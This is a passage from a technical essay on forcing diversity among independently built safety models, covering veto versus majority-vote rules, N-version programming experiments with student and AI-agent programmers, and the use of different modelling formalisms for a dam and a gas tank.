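$$q_{\text{free}} = q_B^2\,(\alpha k + 1 - \alpha)^2$$

Free choice is better only if (αk + 1 − α)² is less than k. Taking square roots and solving for α gives

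$$\alpha > \frac{1-\sqrt{k}}{1-k} = \frac{1}{1+\sqrt{k}}$$

If A produces inadequate models a tenth as often as B, k is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.76, so builders left to themselves would have to choose A 76% of the time to match forcing. If they choose at random, forcing is always better unless the methods are equally good, in which case it makes no difference.

Suppose half of B's models and a twentieth of A's are inadequate. With forcing, the probability of the worst case, in which both models are inadequate, is 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. With free choice, if 70 per cent of builders choose A, it is 0.034. Forcing lowers the risk because it rules out pairs of two B models, which make up 9 per cent of free pairs but account for two thirds of the risk under free choice.

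The possible loss from forcing is limited if builders are only moderately good at choosing. For a given α, free choice has its greatest advantage when k is (1 − α)/α, and q_free is then 4α(1 − α) times q_forced. With α at 0.7, this factor is 0.84, so forcing can raise the worst-case probability by at most 19 per cent, however good or bad the methods are. But the gain from forcing has no upper limit if A turns out to be far better than B. With α at 0.9, forcing could multiply the worst-case probability by up to 2.8. If every builder would have chosen A, forcing multiplies it by 1/k, which is 10 in the example.

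Popov and colleagues describe that last case as a dilemma for a designer who has strong evidence that one method is better. Using it twice gives the lower worst-case figure, while using both methods gives more hope that the models' failures won't overlap. They know of no theory that predicts the size of that benefit, and the table of five methods shows that either choice can turn out better.

The theorem needs the quality of one builder's model to be unaffected by the quality of the other's. This is a weaker assumption than independent failures, and it doesn't require the methods to produce different mistakes. Two builders who both ask the same AI system for help might violate even this weaker assumption. Forcing diversity also doesn't help with a blind spot that everyone shares, such as the landslides in the earlier example. Every model then misses the requirement, so q_A and q_B are both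 1 and the pair is certain to be inadequate under either policy.

Popov and colleagues check the result against 246 programs written to solve Factovisors, a mathematical problem that researchers have since also used to study AI-written programs. They included only programs that failed on at most 1 per cent of cases. Of the 217 programs in C, 45 had faults, as did 3 of the 29 in Pascal. Pascal was the better method, with about half the rate of faulty programs, but only 12 per cent of the programs used it.

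| | Free choice of language | One C and one Pascal program | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both programs faulty (worst case) | 3.9% | 2.1% | 1.80 |
| Both fail on some of the same cases (observed) | 2.3% | 1.6% | 1.43 |

Forcing helped, but by less than the worst-case figures suggested. Among pairs in which both programs were faulty, 40 per cent of the freely chosen pairs had no failures in common, compared with only 24 per cent of the mixed pairs. The 24 per cent rests on just three faulty Pascal programs, so the difference may be chance, but there is no sign that C and Pascal programmers made usefully different mistakes. The mixed pairs did better because each was certain to contain a program in the less error-prone language. Anyone who knew about Pascal's advantage could have used two Pascal programs and had a worst-case figure of about 1.1 per cent.

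I expect that forcing world models to differ will often help in the same way, by protecting against a bad method, whether or not it changes which dangers the builders overlook.

### More builders than methods

An operator may have five builders but know of only three suitable methods. Littlewood and Miller proved that, under the either-may-veto rule and with no reason to prefer one method over another, it is best to use every method and spread the builders across them as evenly as possible. Littlewood and colleagues give the example of five builds and three methods, where using A twice, B twice and C once (AABBC) is better than using A three times and B and C once each (AAABC).

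The reason is a small extension of the argument for mixed pairs. On a given demand, write a, b and c for the three difficulties. All five models fail with probability a³bc under AAABC and a²b²c under AABBC. Someone who can't tell A from B is as likely to end up with ABBBC as with AAABC, so the fair comparison is with the average of those two:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(a^3bc + ab^3c\right) - a^2b^2c = \tfrac{1}{2}\,abc\,(a-b)^2$$

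This is never negative, so the even spread is at least as good on every demand.

In the earlier dam example, equation models failed on 10 per cent of storms and 50 per cent of gate faults, while discrete-event models failed on 50 per cent of storms and 10 per cent of gate faults. Four equation models all fail on about 3.1 demands in a thousand. Replacing one with a discrete-event model lowers this to 0.65, replacing two lowers it to 0.25, and replacing three raises it to 0.65 again.

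### Why a majority vote changes the answer

These results depend on the rule that either model can veto. Under majority rule, forcing diversity can do harm even when the methods are equally good. In the earlier example, three methods each failed in two of three rare situations, and a vote among one model of each kind was wrong 1.5 times as often as a vote among three models built by a single method.

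That example is the worst case for models with these failure rates. The three models have six failures between them, and a wrong vote requires two, so at most three votes can be wrong. In the example, the failures fall exactly in pairs. If each model instead failed in two situations where the others were right, the vote would always be right. An operator who plans to take a vote therefore needs to know how the methods' weaknesses overlap, but usually nobody knows this.

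A pair with a veto can also be safer than a trio with a vote. Suppose each model has a probability p of being free of dangerous errors and, in the worst case, flawed models always fail together. The pair is unsafe with probability (1 − p)², and the trio with probability (1 − p)²(1 + 2p). As Bishop notes, the pair's risk can be as little as a third of the trio's. If p is 0.9, the probabilities are 1 per cent and 2.8 per cent.

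The vote's advantage is that it can raise fewer false alarms. If each model wrongly blocks 5 per cent of safe plans, a pair in which either model can veto a plan blocks between 5 and 10 per cent of them. A majority vote among three such models would block only 0.7 per cent if their false alarms were independent, and at most 7.5 per cent however they overlapped.

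## Experiments with human and AI programmers

The closest large body of measurements on how often separately built models fail together comes from computer programs. Several research groups have had many people or AI systems write the same program separately, then counted how often the programs failed on the same inputs. These programmers all worked from a written specification, whereas builders of a world model can also be wrong about the world, so the results below probably understate how often world models would fail together.

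### Twenty-seven student programs

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each write the decision program for a simple anti-missile system. The program receives up to 100 radar echoes as points on a plane, checks fifteen conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, which were different for each student so that they would not remove the same mistakes from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million further inputs and counted a failure whenever any of a program's 241 results differed from those of a carefully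 tested reference program.

Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average program failed on 702 of the million inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If failures had been independent, this would have been expected on about 127 inputs, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

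Knight and Leveson measured the excess with a *z-statistic*. Write p_i for the share of inputs on which program i fails. If failures are independent, the probabilities that no program fails on an input, that exactly one fails, and that more than one fails are

$$P_0=\prod_i(1-p_i),\qquad P_1=\sum_i p_i\prod_{j\neq i}(1-p_j),\qquad P_{\text{more}}=1-P_0-P_1$$

With n inputs, of which K make two or more programs fail,

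$$z=\frac{K-nP_{\text{more}}}{\sqrt{nP_{\text{more}}(1-P_{\text{more}})}}$$

The statistic z is the number of standard deviations by which the observed count exceeds the expected one. A z above 2.33 was enough to reject independence at the 99 per cent level, and the students' programs had a z of 100.51. A high z shows that failures are not independent, but it is a poor measure of how closely they are linked, because it also grows with the number of tests. Ten million inputs with the same failure rates would have given a z of about 318.

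Popov and colleagues paired programs from different universities and found that both programs in a pair failed on an average of 10.9 inputs in a million. That is about 30 times more often than if their failures were independent, but 64 times less often than a single program fails. People who cite only one of these comparisons reach opposite conclusions about whether the second program is worth having, depending on which one they cite.

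Popov and colleagues warn against applying either ratio to another project. If better methods made every program a hundred times more reliable, a pair would fail together about once in a billion inputs if the factor of 30 still held, but about once in ten million if the factor of 64 did. We have no theory for predicting which would hold. Even within this experiment, the ratios depend on which programs are included. One Irvine program produced 9,656 of the 18,962 failures. Without it, pairs fail together about 79 times more often than independence predicts, rather than 30, and only 33 times less often than a single program, rather than 64.

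The pairs also varied widely around these averages. Of the 162 pairs across the two universities, only 36 ever failed on the same input. In 72 pairs at least one program never failed, and in the other 54 both failed at times but never together. At the other extreme, one Irvine program failed on all 323 inputs that one Virginia program failed on, so pairing them would have gained nothing over using the Virginia program alone.

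About half of the 45 mistakes in the code occurred in more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student remembered only one of these cases. One of the resulting programs failed 231 times and another 37 times, always on inputs where the first failed too. Knight and Leveson didn't think the specification had caused any of the shared mistakes.

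A shared mistake does not always lead to joint failures. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which goes wrong when a computer rounds its numbers. This mistake made each of their programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made programs fail together on only eight inputs. Conversely, *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) reports apparently different mistakes that made programs fail on the same inputs, because some special cases cause trouble in several parts of the problem. Two dam models could likewise fail in the same storm for unrelated reasons, and auditors who compared them line by line would find no shared mistake.

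The experiment annoyed people who promoted separately written programs as a route to very high reliability. Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of the technique, and several of his former students argued that a more rigorous development process would have removed most of the shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that a NASA study of 20 programs, developed much as the critics recommended, had reached the same conclusion. They added that they had never called the technique useless. A majority vote among three of the students' programs failed on about 40 inputs in a million.

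### The same task for AI agents

Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) gave the original specification to five AI coding agents. A coding agent is an AI model together with software that lets it edit files and run programs. The 69 attempts used 23 models and three programming languages (Pascal, Python and Rust), and 48 of them produced a program that passed the 200 preliminary tests. On a million further inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. But two or more programs failed on 429 of the inputs, whereas 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently (z = 29.2).

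The excess is 3.7 times, compared with the students' tenfold excess, largely because one very poor program raises the number of coincidences expected by chance. That program failed on 10,469 inputs, so it would often have failed together with others by chance, and it accounts for about 84 of the 115 expected coincidences. Without it, about 31 would be expected if failures were independent, and at least 419 were observed. There is also a large excess within each language. Independence predicts 24 joint failures among the Python programs, 5 among the Rust programs and 3 among the Pascal programs, but there were 419 in each language.

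To see which programs fail alike, Ron and colleagues compared *failure vectors*. A program's failure vector is a list with one entry per input, 1 if the program fails on it and 0 if not. The correlation between two such lists is

$$\varphi=\frac{p_{AB}-p_Ap_B}{\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}}$$

where p_A and p_B are the two failure rates and p_AB is the rate at which both fail. If φ is 1, the programs fail on exactly the same inputs. It is 0 if the failures overlap only as much as chance would produce, and negative if they overlap less.

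Of the 210 pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 121 had a φ of exactly 1, meaning that both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Changing the language or the agent made little difference. Failures were identical in 63 per cent of same-language pairs and 55 per cent of different-language pairs, and in 65 per cent of same-agent pairs and 55 per cent of different-agent pairs. Since only 21 programs ever failed, 121 identical pairs are possible only if 16 of those programs share one set of failing inputs and two of the others share another. The 16 were written in three languages by different companies' AI systems.

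Most of them had made the same mistake in geometry. Two of the fifteen conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many of the programs computed the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Take the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1). A circle of radius 5 contains all three, but the circle through them has a radius of 13, because they lie almost on a straight line. If the permitted radius is 6, the points fit, but a program with this mistake gives the wrong answer.

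Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explanation fits a rarer problem, in which the specification left open how to measure an angle and some programs by Gemini, Google's model, measured it differently from the reference program. But the question about the circle seems clear enough, and a better specification might not have helped. The AI systems seem to have used a familiar formula that doesn't apply to every triangle. The equivalent in a dam model would be every builder using a standard spillway formula at water levels where it no longer holds.

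Ron and colleagues then tried every possible majority vote among three of the 48 programs. The average number of failures per million fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio, and 11,844 of the 17,296 trios never failed. They conclude that using separately written AI programs is a useful engineering strategy. However, the one program with 10,469 failures accounts for 218 of the single-program average of 387 (10,469 ÷ 48), which is more than half. Without that program, the single-program average is 173 and the published counts imply a trio average of about 123, so voting removes 29 per cent of failures instead of 66 per cent.

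Voting protects a trio well against one bad program, because the other two outvote it, but it doesn't help when two of the programs share the circle mistake. The 5,452 trios that failed did so on an average of 416 inputs, almost as many as the 419 on which each of the sixteen identical programs failed.

The either-may-veto rule does better here, because one sound program is enough. The published counts imply that both AI programs in a pair fail on about 57 inputs in a million on average. Pairs of student programs failed together on only 11 in a million. The AI programs were better individually, but they were more alike and did worse in pairs. This comparison is rough, because the two experiments generated their inputs separately. Shape of Code adds that later studies of human programmers found much lower error rates than the students', so the AI programs' individual advantage may be smaller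 than it looks.

OpenAI's Codex stood out among the agents because all eleven of its programs that passed the preliminary tests handled the full million inputs without a failure. An operator who had known this could have used any one of them without a vote.

### Pairs of languages, and pairs of people and AI

If AI systems make the same mistakes as one another, a person might be a better partner for an AI system than a second AI system. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, tested this on three problems from a programming-contest website, including Factovisors. Contestants had submitted the human programs years before AI could write code. For the AI programs, the researchers asked 14 models for a total of 24,800 programs per problem, in C, C++, Java and Pascal.

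They treat a pair as failing only if both programs fail, which matches the either-may-veto rule. Their measure is the *reliability improvement ratio*:

$$R=\frac{\text{average failure rate of single programs}}{\text{average failure rate of pairs}}$$

The factor of 64 for the students' programs is a ratio of this kind. An R of 1 means that the second program adds nothing. If failures are independent and both programs have failure rate p, R is 1/p, so the highest R one could normally hope for depends on how good the programs are. To compare groups fairly, Almeida and colleagues discard the least reliable programs from each group until the averages match. On a problem called 3n+1, with the average failure rate at one in ten thousand, they obtained these ratios:

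| Pair | R |
|---|---|
| Two human programs | 168 |
| Two programs drawn at random from a mixed pool of human and AI programs | 561 |
| Two AI programs | 3,345 |
| One human program and one AI program | 6,342 |
| Independent failures | 10,000 |

Drawing pairs at random from a pool of human and AI programs was much worse than requiring one program of each kind, because many random pairs consist of two human programs. On Factovisors, at a failure rate of one in a hundred thousand, the forced human–AI pairs again had the highest R, at 407, compared with 212 for two human programs and 119 for two AI programs.

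In some of the 3n+1 groups, human–AI pairs failed together less often than independence predicts. Theory allows this negative correlation, but Littlewood and colleagues knew of only a contrived example. The program receives two whole numbers, i and j, and must find the longest of certain number sequences that start between them. About 43 per cent of the human programs failed on 3,725 of the 5,000 test cases. The commercial AI models, such as Gemini and GPT, failed on only about 2.5 per cent of attempts at those cases. The test cases pair each i from 1 to 100 with each j from 1 to 50, and i is larger than j in exactly 3,725 of them. The negative correlation probably arose because many contestants assumed that the smaller number would come first.

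The open-weight models mostly failed on the same cases as the people, perhaps because they had picked up the assumption from human code. An AI builder is therefore not necessarily a good partner for a human one. In this experiment, the stronger AI models did not share the human blind spot.

Forcing programs to be in different languages also worked well on some problems. On 3n+1, at a failure rate of one in twenty thousand, an AI program in C++ paired with one in Java gave an R of 44,378, compared with 193 for a human pair in the same languages. On Factovisors, at a failure rate of one in ten thousand, the human pair had the higher R, at 817 compared with 349 for the AI pair.

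Several other ways of forcing a difference achieved little:

- Human pairs with one program in C and one in C++, which are closely related languages, often did no better than two programs in the same language.
- Pascal was a poor choice for AI systems. On 3n+1, 66 per cent of their Pascal programs didn't work at all, and the rest included too few reliable ones for a comparison at low failure rates.
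- Raising the *temperature*, a setting that makes an AI model's choice of words more random, made AI programs fail together less often on two of the three problems. But it also produced fewer working programs, about half as many on Factovisors, and it did nothing for human–AI pairs.

On the remaining problem, Factors and Factorials, the commercial models failed more than a fifth of the time on 98 of the 99 test cases. Almeida and colleagues suspect that the models misinterpreted details such as the required output format. Among highly reliable programs for this problem, two human ones made a better pair (R of 2,093) than two AI ones (1,206).

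The largest ratios can mislead. Human programs paired with open-weight AI programs reached an R of more than 2.9 million on 3n+1, but Almeida and colleagues call this figure deceptive because nearly all of the pair's reliability came from the human program. The AI programs failed often, but in scattered places that rarely overlapped with the human failures. They also warn that after so many programs are discarded, a single kind of mistake may dominate the few faulty ones left, which can inflate R. The ratio of 44,378 for C++ and Java may be inflated in this way, since it is more than twice the value expected if the programs failed independently.

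Before any programs were discarded, the ratios were far smaller. Two AI programs generated at the same temperature had an R of at most 4.7 on any of the three problems, and human–AI pairs had an R between 2.3 and 15. To discard bad dam models in the same way, an operator would need a large set of cases with known answers.

### Changing the model, the language or the prompt

A dam operator who uses AI builders can change several things at once and would like to know which matters most. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best comparison because it covers far more tasks. The researchers had twelve AI models attempt 224 contest problems in five languages, using three kinds of prompt: a plain instruction, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. Five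 attempts at each combination produced about 200,000 programs. The researchers dropped the 41 per cent that failed a few basic tests.

For each pair of programs, they compared the number of tests that both failed, O, with the number expected by chance, E. If the programs fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests, E is F₁F₂/T, and

$$Z=\frac{O-E}{\sqrt{\dfrac{F_1F_2(T-F_1)(T-F_2)}{T^2(T-1)}}}$$

This Z differs from Knight and Leveson's z, which covers a whole group of programs at once. The average Z was 2.04 on ordinary tests, and 66 per cent of pairs failed together significantly more often than chance would explain.

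On *edge cases*, such as inputs of the largest permitted size, the average Z rose from 2.04 to 3.39. Nogueira and colleagues conclude that failures become more alike on difficult inputs, but most of the rise probably comes from the larger number of tests. The formula for Z can be rearranged as φ√(T − 1), where φ is the correlation between failure vectors and T is the number of tests. Each problem had ten ordinary tests and about 21 edge cases, so Z would rise to about 3 even if the correlation stayed the same. The choice of AI model seems to matter more on edge cases. Programs by the same model had a Z that was 0.36 higher than programs by different models on ordinary tests and 0.78 higher on edge cases, a larger increase than the extra tests would explain.

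To measure the practical benefit, Nogueira and colleagues took majority votes among three or five programs. *Redundancy effectiveness* is the improvement that the vote actually achieved, as a share of the improvement it would have achieved with independent failures:

$$\text{effectiveness}=\frac{\text{reliability of the vote}-\text{average reliability of its members}}{\text{reliability of the vote if independent}-\text{average reliability of its members}}$$

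Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, but would have raised it to roughly 0.95 if the programs had failed independently. The effectiveness of voting was 0.44, barely above the 0.43 for three programs.

| What the programs have in common | Effectiveness, three programs | Effectiveness, five programs |
|---|---|---|
| Same AI model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Same programming language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
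| Same kind of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| All combinations | 0.43 | 0.44 |

Using a single AI model throughout removes almost half of the benefit. Using a single language removes a little, and using a single kind of prompt removes hardly any, even though one prompt was an explicit request for unusual solutions. Telling one AI system to think differently each time will therefore probably add little variety to the world models it produces.

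The choice of models matters as well as the number. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the pair with the least similar failures, reached an effectiveness of 0.69 with five programs. For one combination of two weak models, voting among five programs gave worse results than using one program. No combination was more reliable than the best model alone, since GPT-OSS had a reliability of 0.98 and the most reliable combination, GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, reached 0.97. That comparison applies to majority votes. If either program could veto, adding a weaker one could not have caused an extra false clearance.

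Nogueira and colleagues also read through about 650 faulty programs to find out why they failed. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same underlying flaw. The task was to work out whether values on a grid were connected, but these programs looked only at totals such as the grid's dimensions instead of the arrangement. The researchers describe this as an illusion of diversity. That seems too harsh for a system with a veto, where different patterns of failure are useful whatever their cause. But the shared flaw is a good reason not to trust a pair of such programs on new kinds of input, where it could make both fail.

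### Why the results look so different

These studies can be summarised as showing anything from an improvement of several thousand times to less than half of the possible gain. Much of the disagreement disappears if we compare them by the share of a single program's failures that the combination removes. At the failure rates in the two missile experiments, combining programs that failed independently would remove more than 99 per cent of those failures, so the share actually removed is close to redundancy effectiveness.

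| Experiment | Combination | Failures removed | Without the worst program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | Pair, fails only if both fail | 98% | 97% |
| Knight and Leveson | Majority of three | 94% | not available |
| Ron and colleagues | Pair, fails only if both fail | 85% | 70% |
| Ron and colleagues | Majority of three | 66% | 29% |
| Nogueira and colleagues | Majority of five | 44% of what independence would remove | not available |

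An R of 168 is only a sixtieth of what independence would give, but on this scale it means that the pair avoids 99.4 per cent of a single program's failures. Ratios such as R put great weight on the last few failures, which is appropriate for a dam, where the target failure rate may be one in a million. Effectiveness is more informative when a single program fails fairly often and the operator wants to know whether more programs are worth the money.

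The voting rule accounts for another part of the difference. In Ron and colleagues' data, pairs of programs with a veto remove more failures than trios with a vote. All of Almeida and colleagues' results assume a veto, while all of Nogueira and colleagues' assume a vote. Nogueira and colleagues also count a vote as a success only if it gets every test for a problem right, so a vote that corrects nine mistakes out of ten gets no credit.

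The tasks differ too. Nogueira and colleagues left out problems that AI systems found very easy or very hard. Almeida and colleagues used only three problems, and their results depended heavily on one or two traps, such as the order of i and j. With so few traps, it is largely luck whether two groups of programmers fall into the same one. Nogueira and colleagues' 224 problems are therefore better evidence of what to expect on an unfamiliar task, while the three problems show how large the gain can be if the builders' blind spots differ.

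Researchers also disagree about how much the working method matters. Brilliant and colleagues doubted that minor changes to programmers' working conditions would do much to prevent joint failures. Almeida and colleagues, however, cite a later experiment by Cai, Lyu and Vouk in which better training, a stable specification and a cleaner process greatly reduced such failures. This suggests giving the builders of a world model the best available training and tools before commissioning a second model.

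Finally, the AI models differed in strength. Ron and colleagues used models including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Almeida and colleagues also used Gemini 3.1 Pro, but most of their models were older or much smaller. Nogueira and colleagues left out the largest models, partly because of cost, and used ones such as GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku. AI companies have since released stronger models than these, so the failure rates are out of date.

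The correlations may also have changed, but the direction is less clear. In Nogueira and colleagues' data, the stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, which is encouraging for combining models. But programs by the same strong model still tended to fail together. Stronger models also had fewer of the simple flaws that weaker ones shared, so their remaining mistakes may be ones that are hard for everyone to avoid.

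All three AI studies also used problems that had been public for years, so the AIs may have seen solutions during training. Testing stronger AIs on the same problems wouldn't remove this limit. An AI building a world model of a particular dam would have no published solution to learn from, so it would probably make more mistakes than these experiments suggest.

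## Assigning different formalisms

The AI systems that repeated one another's geometry mistake did so in three programming languages. A programmer with the wrong formula in mind can write it in any of them. The formalisms of world models differ more deeply than programming languages do. Someone who models a dam with differential equations starts from quantities and how fast they change, while someone who models it with a Petri net starts from the events that can occur. Each has to write down facts that the other can leave out, so they may make different mistakes.

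### One dam in four formalisms

*Differential equations* describe quantities that change continuously. In this formalism, the water balance becomes

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = I(t) - g\,q(S)$$

Here S is the water in storage, I is the rate of inflow, g is the number of open gates, and q(S) is the rate at which one gate releases water. That rate is about 2.5 million cubic metres a day, and higher when the reservoir is full. The single symbol q(S) expresses this dependence on water level. But g looks like a constant that the plan sets, so the builder may forget that a gate can fail to open. To include that possibility, the builder has to switch between several equations at random moments.

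A *Petri net* is a kind of discrete-event model in which tokens move between *places*. A *transition* can fire when each of its input places holds a token. It removes those tokens and puts new ones in its output places. A net for the dam's gates might start with two tokens in "Working", one in "Crew free", and these transitions:

| Transition | Takes a token from | Puts a token in |
|---|---|---|
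| Jam | Working | Jammed |
| Start repair | Jammed and Crew free | Under repair |
| Finish repair | Under repair | Working and Crew free |

This net has only five possible states, and in two of them neither gate works. The double failure follows from letting each gate jam, so the builder didn't have to think of it separately. In the earlier example, the discrete-event builder left out two jams in one day as too rare. A plain Petri net contains no probabilities, so its builder can't leave out a state for that reason.

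Water is harder to describe this way because tokens come in whole numbers. If one token is a million cubic metres, a gate that passes 2.5 million has to be modelled as passing either two tokens or three. Suppose the builder rounds up and 12 million cubic metres flow in. The reservoir then ends up exactly full in the model, when in reality a million cubic metres would go over the top.

*Probabilistic programs* are computer programs in which some values are random draws. Software then works out how likely each outcome is. This fragment describes a quiet night with a forecast inflow of 5 million cubic metres and a plan to open both gates:

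```
inflow   = normal(mean 5, standard deviation 1)
jam_1    = true with probability 0.01
jam_2    = true with probability 0.01
release  = 2.5 × (number of gates that are not jammed)
overflow = (inflow − release > 6)
```

The probability of an overflow is about 2 in 100,000. Uncertainty is easy to state in such a program, but the random draws are independent unless the builder links them. Suppose that half of all jams are due to power failures, which stop both gates at once. Each gate still jams on about one night in a hundred, but the probability of an overflow is now about 8 in 10,000, forty times higher. Adding the power supply takes only one more line, but the builder has to think of including it.

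The builder also has to give every uncertain event a probability, even if nobody has a basis for one. ARIA wants its common modelling language to allow possible outcomes without stated probabilities, as a plain Petri net does.

*Agent-based models* simulate individuals who follow rules and react to one another. For the dam, these might be the operators of several dams on the same river. A builder who writes a rule for each operator may discover that two dams upstream release water on the same night as this one, because all the operators saw the same forecast. The differential equation includes those upstream releases only as part of I(t), which the builder takes as given. But the agent-based builder has to remember to subtract released water from one reservoir and add it to the next, whereas the builder of an equation model starts by writing that balance. Rahmandad and Sterman (2007), in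 *Heterogeneity and Network Structure in the Dynamics of Diffusion*, note that simulating individuals takes so much computing and mental effort that modellers may test fewer variations and include less of the world in their models.

### A gas tank in four versions

ARIA's *SDCPNs* (2026) is incidentally a good example of how much the choice of formalism matters. It explains the *stochastic dynamic coloured Petri net*, which adds random timing, data attached to each token, and differential equations to a plain Petri net. Mariken Everdij and Henk Blom developed this formalism in the Netherlands in the early 2000s to estimate the risk of mid-air collisions. As an example, the post models a supplier who keeps customers' tanks filled with liquid gas, first as a plain Petri net and then in three increasingly elaborate versions.

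In the plain Petri net, a tank has room for 54 units, and the supplier orders 12 more when the level drops to 15. The tank can never fill up, so its relief valve never opens. In the last version, which has equations for pressure, a nearly full tank opens its valve repeatedly, because some of the liquid boils off and the trapped gas raises the pressure. ARIA deliberately left pressure out of the first version to keep it simple. A builder who knew only plain Petri nets might have left it out without noticing, validly proved that the valve in the model never opens, and wrongly concluded that a real tank never vents.

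The plain net also reveals an error that the timed versions would probably miss. In a variant, the supplier sends a new load after every 8 units the customer uses, without counting what boils off. If enough gas boils off, the tank runs dry before the customer has used 8 units, so no order goes out and the customer can't use any more gas to trigger one. Checking every reachable state exposes this deadlock. In a simulation at the rates ARIA uses for one customer, 0.8 units of use and 0.16 of boil-off an hour, an order would go out about every ten hours and the deadlock would almost never appear. But if the customer's factory shut down, boil-off at that rate would empty a tank with 42 units in eleven days.

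Leaving out time also causes false alarms. In the plain net, the customer can use up a whole tank before a tanker sets off, because nothing limits how quickly one event follows another. Under the rule that either model may veto a plan, a model like this could block many safe plans.

Adding time introduces a different error. Modellers often assume that waiting times follow an *exponential distribution*, which has simple mathematics but allows very short waits. ARIA warns that a tanker journey with an average of six hours will sometimes take minutes in the model and sometimes a day. Suppose repairs at the dam also take six hours on average, including a three-hour drive. With an exponential distribution, 39 per cent of the simulated repairs finish before the crew could have arrived, so a plan that relies on quick repairs will look much safer than it is.

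The formalism also affects what a verifier can prove. It can check every state of a plain net if there are finitely many, but not if tokens carry continuous values such as pressure. ARIA describes formal guarantees for such models as an open research problem, and for now offers simulation, including methods that concentrate on rare events. Two dam builders using different formalisms may therefore get different kinds of evidence, such as a proof about a crude model and an estimate from a detailed one.

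### Errors that survive translation

Suppose an operator tries to save money by having someone translate a finished water balance into a Petri net. The translator turns water into tokens, and inflow and release into transitions. The net omits jammed gates because the equation did. If the translation is faithful, both models fail on the same demands, and the second adds no protection. A new formalism helps by making the builder think about different things, so the builder has to start from the real dam.

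Even builders who start from the real dam can all leave out the hillside, as in the landslide example. They may also use the same numbers. The equation, the program and the Petri net described above each use a figure of 2.5 million cubic metres a day for each gate. If silt has reduced that to 2 million, all three are wrong. The timed versions of ARIA's gas tank all assume that customers draw gas at a constant average rate, whether as random events or as a smooth flow, so none of them would predict a shortage after a lasting rise in demand.

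An operator can decide whether a second formalism is worthwhile by asking, for each error that seems likely, whether a builder could make it just as easily in the other formalism. The answer is nearly always yes for a wrong number or a missing hillside, but it is less likely to be yes for a missing gate failure.

### Joining formalisms or setting them against each other

Engineers who use several formalisms usually want one good model. In *multi-paradigm modelling*, as Hans Vangheluwe, Juan de Lara and Pieter Mosterman described it in 2002, engineers model each part of a system explicitly, in the formalism and at the level of detail that suit it best. For a car's power window, they might use equations for the motor and a state diagram for the button.

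The parts then have to work together. *Computer Aided Multi-Paradigm Modelling* compares two ways to do this. In *co-simulation*, each part runs in its own simulator and the simulators exchange results. Engineers can see what happened in each run, but they can no longer answer more general questions, such as whether a Petri net can ever deadlock. The alternative is to transform every part into a single formalism. A *formalism transformation graph* shows the available transformations, and the best target formalism depends on the question. For simulation, the paper suggests DEVS, a general formalism for systems that change when events occur.

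Forced diversity instead needs two builders who each model the whole dam and can contradict each other. If one models only the water and the other only the gates, neither can contradict the other. We can compare the two approaches using the earlier figures, in which equation models fail on 10 per cent of storms and 50 per cent of gate faults, while discrete-event models fail on 50 per cent of storms and 10 per cent of gate faults. Suppose that a joined model has the better part of each, so that it fails on 10 per cent of both, and that it takes as much work as two ordinary models.

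| What the operator commissions | Work, in ordinary models | Probability of false clearance |
|---|---|---|
| One equation model | 1 | 0.03 |
| One joined model | 2 | 0.01 |
| One equation and one discrete-event model, either may veto | 2 | 0.005 |
| Two joined models, either may veto | 4 | 0.001 |
| Two equation and two discrete-event models, any may veto | 4 | 0.00025 |

For the same amount of work, the rival models do better than the joined model. In a storm, the joined model fails as often as its equations do, while the rivals both fail only if the discrete-event model is wrong too. Even a crude second model catches half of the errors, but the rivals will raise more false alarms.

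This calculation leaves out cases that require both kinds of knowledge. In a moderate storm with one gate jammed, the equation builder may have left out the jam and the discrete-event builder may have modeled the water incorrectly, so both approve the plan. A combined model could get it right. ARIA notes that failures in systems where computers control physical processes often come from the interaction between the two sides. For a dam, it may therefore be best to require each builder to model both sides, with a different main formalism, even if half of each model is rough.

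Two practices from multi-paradigm modelling apply here. The first is to check beforehand that a formalism can express the safety specification, because a builder can't veto an overflow that the formalism has no way to describe. The second is to make transformations between formalisms explicit so that other people can inspect them. Operators can use these transformations to compare finished models, but should not show either builder a translation of the other's work until both models are finished.

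Software for working in several formalisms is becoming easier to use. In CatColab, a web tool from the Topos Institute, users choose a "logic" for each model. The institute's *Introducing CatColab* (2024) describes the five initial logics, including causal loop diagrams and stock-and-flow diagrams, which resemble a drawing of the water balance. Its *CatColab v0.4* (2026) describes the addition of Petri nets. CatColab can run one net as differential equations or as a random simulation, or check which states the net can reach. All three analyses share the net's assumptions, so if it has no transition for a jammed gate, they all leave out jams.

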